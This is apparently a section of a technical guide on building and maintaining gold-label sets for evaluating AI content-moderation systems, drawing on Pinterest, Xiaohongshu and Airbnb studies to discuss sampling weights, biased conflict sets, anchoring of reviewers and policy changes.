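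The reason for a verdict deserves its own field because people can agree on a label but disagree about why it applies. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) looked at posts that two models labelled differently under the policy of Bluesky, a social network, and found that the models' policy citations also differed substantially. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, annotators agreed in 60 percent of cases on which model cited the policy better, but in only 40 percent on which decision was better.

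The selection probability is easy to record when the team draws the sample but often impossible to work out later. In the 10,000-decision example, it is 300/9,600, or 1/32, for each spot-checked decision. If reviewers run out of time after the 250 top-ranked conflicts, the other 150 have no chance of selection, and no later calculation can make the 250 represent them. The team should then read at least a random sample of those 150.

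Items with the verdict "policy unclear" or "not enough information" get a record too, but no gold label.

### Three uses and two sets

Teams use gold labels to measure systems, to rewrite policies or prompts, and to train models. Training can mean adjusting a model's parameters, or storing the labelled items as examples that a system looks up when it decides a new case. Teams must not use the labels they keep for measurement in the other two ways, because a system that has seen an answer can repeat it without being able to decide new cases correctly.

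The problem is clearest in systems that look up stored examples. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. A model condenses each post into its topic, main claim and most telling phrases, and software finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of past decisions. Each case has a similarity threshold and votes for its own label if the new post is close enough. If no case is close enough, a person decides. If the team tested this system on a post that was already in the library, the software would find an exact match, which would vote for the right label even if the system handled new posts badly.

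Rewriting prompts causes a less obvious version of the same problem. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 200 gold items, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 90 percent. Some will score higher than others by luck. If their errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 94 percent on average, and the team will announce a four-point gain that doesn't exist. Prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same items, which makes the false gain smaller but doesn't remove it.

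The team should divide its verdicts at random into a measurement set and a working set before anyone uses them. Copies of the same joke, or several messages from one conversation, should go into the same set. Otherwise, the system will be developed on near-copies of the examples used to test it.

The division need not make the measurement much less precise. In the 10,000-decision example, the team could set aside a random 100 of the 400 conflicts for measurement, along with all 300 spot checks, and put the other 300 conflicts into the working set. Each of the 100 would stand for four conflicts. The margin of error for the model's error rate would stay at about 1.1 percentage points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the agreements. The working set would still have three quarters of the conflicts, which are the most useful items for fixing a prompt.

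A measurement set becomes less reliable as people keep using its scores to choose between systems. Every few months, the team can move the oldest items into the working set and replace them with new ones chosen in the same way. Items in the working set should never move into the measurement set.

### Pinterest's golden set

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a large platform keeps its gold labels. Policy experts write the rules, and highly trained specialists label a "golden set" that serves as the standard for judging all other labelers, from hired reviewers to language models. Pinterest accepts a small set and a high cost per label in return for labels it can trust.

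Three automated processes keep the set current:

- One records every version of each policy with its permitted labels, so that each decision refers to a fixed version of the rules.
- Another gathers candidates from user reports and from samples of what users view, chooses some for the specialists to label, and publishes the enlarged set as a new version that nobody can alter afterwards.
- The last runs whenever a new version appears. It measures the set itself, then scores the people and models that make decisions in production.

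With fixed versions of the gold labels, a team can repeat an old test. Pinterest reruns the same model and prompt on the same version from time to time. If the score changes, the content and prompt can't be the cause, so engineers look for a software fault. Pinterest also scores the model on only the newest items. A drop there suggests that content has changed in ways the model can't handle.

#### Coverage and divergence

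To measure how varied the golden set is, Pinterest's software converts each image into a list of numbers and assigns it to one of 256 groups of similar images. *Semantic coverage* is the share of these groups with at least one item in the set. For example, a set with items in 230 of the 256 groups has a coverage of about 90 percent.

One item is enough to cover a group, so high coverage doesn't mean that the set can measure performance on each kind of image. The groups also depend on how images look, and two similar images can differ in a detail that changes the correct verdict under the policy. A set with full coverage may include only one of them.

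A separate measure compares the set with what users actually post. If *P* is the distribution of the set over the 256 groups, *Q* the distribution of live content and *M* the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*),

where KL(*P*‖*M*) is the sum of *P* log<sub>2</sub>(*P*/*M*) over the groups. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. With only two groups, a set split 50–50 and live content split 90–10 would have a divergence of about 0.15.

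Pinterest doesn't aim for 0, because it deliberately includes many rare and difficult items, so some scores on the set are a poor guide to everyday performance. On adult content, OpenAI's GPT-5 with a balanced prompt was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than a single non-expert reviewer. It caught 13.5 points more of the violations but also flagged 16.5 points more of the harmless items. These figures imply that about 58 percent of the set breaks the policy. If the same rates held in traffic with 1 percent violations, GPT-5 would be about 16 points less accurate than the reviewer. The real gap is probably smaller, since ordinary harmless items are easier to recognize than the difficult ones in the set.

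Pinterest's engineers also use the golden set as the fixed test for improving their prompts, so the winning prompts' scores are likely to be somewhat too high, for the reason given above. The regular tests on new items should reveal any prompt that works well only on the old ones.

#### Favouring what the set lacks

The specialists can label only a small part of the candidates, so Pinterest trains a model to help choose which ones. The model uses the numbers that describe an image to predict how likely the image is to be in the golden set already. Candidates with a low predicted chance go to the specialists first, because the set contains few images like them.

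Choosing unfamiliar items is very different from choosing conflicts because it ignores whether any system got the item wrong. If unfamiliar items were no more error-prone than the rest, reading them would find key errors no faster than reading at random. Their error rate is probably above average, but it is unlikely to approach that of the conflicts.

Pinterest's rule can also find a kind of content that every system misjudges in the same way, which checking conflicts would miss. It doesn't depend on one model's mistakes, so it is fairer for comparing models. A team can use both rules, reviewing conflicts to correct the answer key and adding unfamiliar items to broaden the set.

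Neither rule gives a random sample. Pinterest calls its method inverse propensity *sampling*, which is easy to confuse with inverse propensity *weighting*, a way of correcting an estimate for unequal chances of selection. Tian and colleagues use the predicted chances to pick items and do not describe correcting the scores this way. If the software always took the candidates with the lowest predicted chance, familiar items would have no chance of selection, and weighting could not correct for their absence.

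### A gold set made of one model's conflicts

Suppose a team saves only the 400 conflicts from the 10,000-decision example and uses them to compare models. Model A, which made the original decisions, was right on 260 of the 400, so it scores 65 percent. Model B has the same overall error rate as A, 2.36 percent, but its errors are independent of A's and of the key's, so it scores about 97.6 percent on the same 400.

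The 400 items are biased against A because they include all of its mistakes except those it shares with the key, but only an ordinary share of B's. Because of this bias, the team would conclude that B is far better. The set would also understate the accuracy of a new version of A that tends to make the same mistakes.

Adding the 300 spot checks isn't enough by itself. On the 700 items together, A would still score only 79.6 percent and B about 97.6. The repair is to divide each error by the item's selection probability. If *e* is 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, π is the selection probability and *N* is the number of items from which the team chose, the error rate is

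(1/*N*) Σ *e*/π.

Each error in a conflict counts once, and each error in a spot check counts 32 times:

| | Errors in 400 conflicts | Errors in 300 spot checks | Weighted errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 140 | 3 | 140 + 96 = 236 | 97.64% |
| Model B (expected) | 9.4 | 7.1 | 9.4 + 226.6 = 236 | 97.64% |

This is the stratified estimate from the section on sampling agreements, applied to a second model. It removes the bias, but the margin of error for the difference between A and B is still about 1.9 percentage points, so 300 spot checks are too few to tell two good models apart.

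The comparison would be more precise if it included the items where B contradicts the original key, about 318 of which are new. Reading them would remove most of the uncertainty about B. It would also uncover about 94 of the 96 errors that A shares with the key, because B's errors are assumed to be independent. Real models share more mistakes, so reading these items would uncover fewer errors if B were a real model.

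#### Evidence from filtered tests

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this distortion in language tests. For one model at a time, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations and removed the test items that most of the classifiers got right. They then scored 18 models on the harder items that remained.

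On one test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most of the models scored between 80 and 90 percent. After the items were filtered with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45 percent. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when it was the one used as the filter, and the order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. These models were small by current standards, but the effect comes from how the items were selected, so it should also appear in larger, newer models.

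The filtered sets also contained more items on which human annotators had disagreed. A set made of conflicts is likely to contain more of these items too, so a comparison between models would depend heavily on the most disputable labels.

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) reports that, in a simulation of medical prediction, a model scored only on hard cases looked worse than it was on all six measures tested, and that weighting the cases recovered its true performance. However, large weights make an estimate less stable, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out. For example, a single error among the spot checks here adds 32 errors to the estimated total.

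#### Choosing items one at a time

Some teams let software choose each item after seeing the earlier verdicts, so that it can look where errors seem likely. *Active Testing* (2021) adapted a weighting method for this. Suppose the software will choose *M* items out of *N*, and the item it picks at step *m* had a chance *Q* of being picked at that step. Its error then has the weight

1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*Q*) − 1).

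If every remaining item is equally likely to be picked, *Q* is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and the weight is 1. If the first of 700 picks from 10,000 items was ten times as likely as average, its weight is about 0.16. The team averages the weighted errors over the *M* items.

The method requires every remaining item to have some chance of being picked. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) ensures this by making a small share of the selection purely random. It also combines the weights with predictions from a cheap second model, as in prediction-powered inference. On tabular and image data, this gave better estimates than earlier methods with the same number of labels. A team needs this extension if it wants to use verdicts on items that reviewers did not choose at random.

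### Gold labels that copy the model's errors

In the next example, some of the gold labels are wrong. A model answers 10,000 items and gets 500, or 5 percent, wrong. Reviewers see each of the model's answers marked on the screen, accept 80 percent of the wrong ones and never reject a right one. They correct 100 errors and save the other 400 wrong answers as gold labels.

Suppose 400 of 10,000 gold labels are wrong, and each matches an error the model made. Scored against these labels, a model that is really 95 percent accurate appears to be 99 percent accurate, because only 100 of its 500 errors are counted. A perfect model would score only 96 percent, because its answers would differ from the 400 wrong labels. A team that trusted these scores would choose the less accurate model.

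GPT-4's inflated score in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues shows that this can happen even with five people per item. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, also scored higher against a key made with its own suggestions, rising from 0.44 to 0.79. On one theme, trust in community organizations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. Tagging required interpretation and the annotators were not specialists, so the effect should be smaller for clear rules and trained reviewers.

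Reviewers who rely on the same automated suggestion also agree with one another, so a high kappa partly measures the suggestion's influence and can't be used to detect it. When annotators saw GPT-4's tags already highlighted on the screen, the share of those tags that all five chose rose from 8 to 38 percent.

The team can fix the problem because each saved verdict has a field for what the reviewer saw. It can exclude every verdict where the reviewer saw a marked answer from the measurement set, or have other people judge a random sample of those verdicts blind. In this example, a sample of 300 would reveal about 12 wrong gold labels, which would put the error rate between about 2 and 7 percent. If the reviewers' results on planted errors show that they accept most wrong answers, the team should do one of these before it reports any score.

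A stored library can spread such errors. CaseLaw keeps labels from daily operation in a separate log until moderators audit a sample. A batch may join the library if at least 95 percent of the sampled labels match the moderators' judgements. A batch in which 4 percent of the labels are wrong would usually pass, and its wrong labels would then influence decisions on similar posts. The moderators need to judge the sample without seeing the recorded labels. If they saw the labels and accepted 80 percent of the wrong ones, even a batch with 20 percent errors would show 96 percent agreement.

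### When a gold label expires

A gold label stops being valid when the policy changes in a way that affects the item, or when new evidence overturns a fact behind the verdict. An item with a correct label can still lose its value as a test if someone has used it in a prompt or in training data. A random sample of last year's posts may also no longer represent this year's, even if every label is correct.

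A policy change can affect many labels at once. Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which expert moderators sorted into four levels of risk. Experts then wrote four exemptions, such as one for factual discussion of a single person that doesn't generalize to a group. The exemptions changed 10,000 labels, or 20 percent. A system that applied the new policy perfectly would be 80 percent accurate when measured against the old labels. The team designed this change as a test, so 20 percent is not a typical figure.

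Stale labels also harm a system that relies on them. This table gives the average precision (the share of posts given a label that deserve it) over the four risk levels:

| System | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw, with labels updated | 84.6% | 82.9% |
| Language model given examples with the old labels | 64.9% | 54.1% |
| Language model given the policy and no examples | 49.8% | 45.9% |

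The model with outdated examples lost about 11 points, and the one without examples lost 4. This suggests that the new policy was also harder to apply, and that outdated labels caused perhaps 7 of the 11 points lost. CaseLaw also chooses a label by a different method, so its advantage over the others has several possible causes.

#### Rechecking old labels

Pinterest's specialists relabel the entire golden set under the new policy and keep both sets of labels. Comparing the two sets shows, before the company changes any system, how many items move from "harmless" to "violation" or the other way. Pinterest then scores its reviewers and models against the new labels only.

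Relabelling everything is feasible for a small expert set, but *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that it is often impractical for larger collections. Xiaohongshu's moderators instead look for cases that the change may affect. They search by keyword and by similarity to example posts, and read only the results. Another way to find candidates is the paired labelling of Chakrabarti and colleagues, in which a system labels the same posts under two wordings and people read the mismatches.

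Each of these searches can miss items, so a team should check a random part of what it didn't find. The whole procedure could be:

1. Close the current version of the gold set and leave it unaltered, so that old results remain reproducible.
2. List the verdicts whose reason cites a changed clause.
3. Have a model label every item under the old and the new policy, and add the items on which its labels differ. Add the results of searches for similar posts and keywords.
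4. Have reviewers judge the listed items blind under the new policy, mixed with a random sample of the unlisted ones.
5. Save each new verdict as a new record with the new policy version. Keep the item's original selection probability, because the way it entered the set hasn't changed.
6. If the sample of unlisted items contains changed labels, widen the search or relabel everything.

Suppose the correct label has changed for 140 of the 700 records in the example. The search lists 150 records, including 120 of those 140, so 20 remain among the 550 it did not list. A random sample of 100 from those 550 would contain between three and four of them on average and would contain none only about 2 percent of the time, so by checking the sample the team would almost certainly learn that its search had missed some.

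### Does feeding verdicts back improve a system?

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Airbnb in which 40 customer support workers judged a language model's suggestions while serving customers. They compared two suggested replies, noted whether they had used one and why, rated the documents the model had drawn on, and listed any missing knowledge. Airbnb collected these judgements on more than 5,000 cases and used them to retrain the system.

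Zhao and colleagues compared the result with the original system and with a version trained on annotations made separately from live work:

| Measure (0 to 1) | Original | Trained on separate annotations | Trained on live judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

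Human judges preferred the retrained model's replies in 60 percent of comparisons and the original's in 33 percent. Both versions with feedback beat the original, which is evidence that people's judgements help. The advantage of live judgements is less certain, because the test data also came from live judgements, so a model trained on similar data may have scored better for that reason.

In the same project, before training, software removed judgements that looked inconsistent, including about a third of those meant for the part that writes replies. Without this filter, the share of relevant documents found was 0.670, no better than with separate annotations. Training on the replies that workers preferred made the model more helpful but its citations less accurate, until the team kept only the preferred replies that workers had used. Training on a mix of old and new judgements worked better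 than training on new ones alone, even for recent cases.

In content moderation, growing CaseLaw's library from 1,000 to 40,000 labelled cases, with everything else fixed, raised the average F1 score from 64.0 to 83.8 percent. The mix of cases mattered about as much as their number. The score fell to 69.3 percent when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.5 percent when three quarters of the cases had near-duplicates. Conflicts often cluster around a few difficult clauses, so a library filled only with conflicts could be both unbalanced and repetitive. The study used expert labels in an offline test and didn't compare them with verdicts from a review.

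*VLM as Policy* (2025) reports that the moderation system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, significantly reduced the rate at which users reported videos in a live test. The control group didn't have the system at all, so the test can't show how much any feedback contributed.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured how much a user's comment helps a model correct a single faulty answer. When errors were planted in answers to hard prompts, a large model fixed 86.3 percent of them without a comment and 95.6 percent with one. For a small model, the comment raised the rate from 49.2 to 80.8 percent. A specific reason clearly helps a model correct the answer it concerns, which is different from learning to handle the next case. On data from real users, the judges preferred the versions written without feedback, although those fixed fewer errors.

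None of these studies compares two otherwise identical copies of a safety system on new content, one with the reviewers' verdicts and one without. A team can run this experiment itself by training or prompting one copy with the working set, leaving the other unchanged, and running both on 10,000 items that neither has seen. With two possible labels, only the items on which the copies disagree can affect the difference in their accuracy, so reviewers need to read only those items, and they should read them blind.

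Suppose the copies differ on 150 of 10,000 items, and the updated one is right on 98 and the old one on 52. The update has reduced the error rate by 0.46 percentage points. Allowing for chance in which items arrived, the improvement is probably between 0.2 and 0.7 points. Reviewers can detect a gain this small by reading the 150 disagreements, but could not have detected it from the 300 spot checks in the measurement set.
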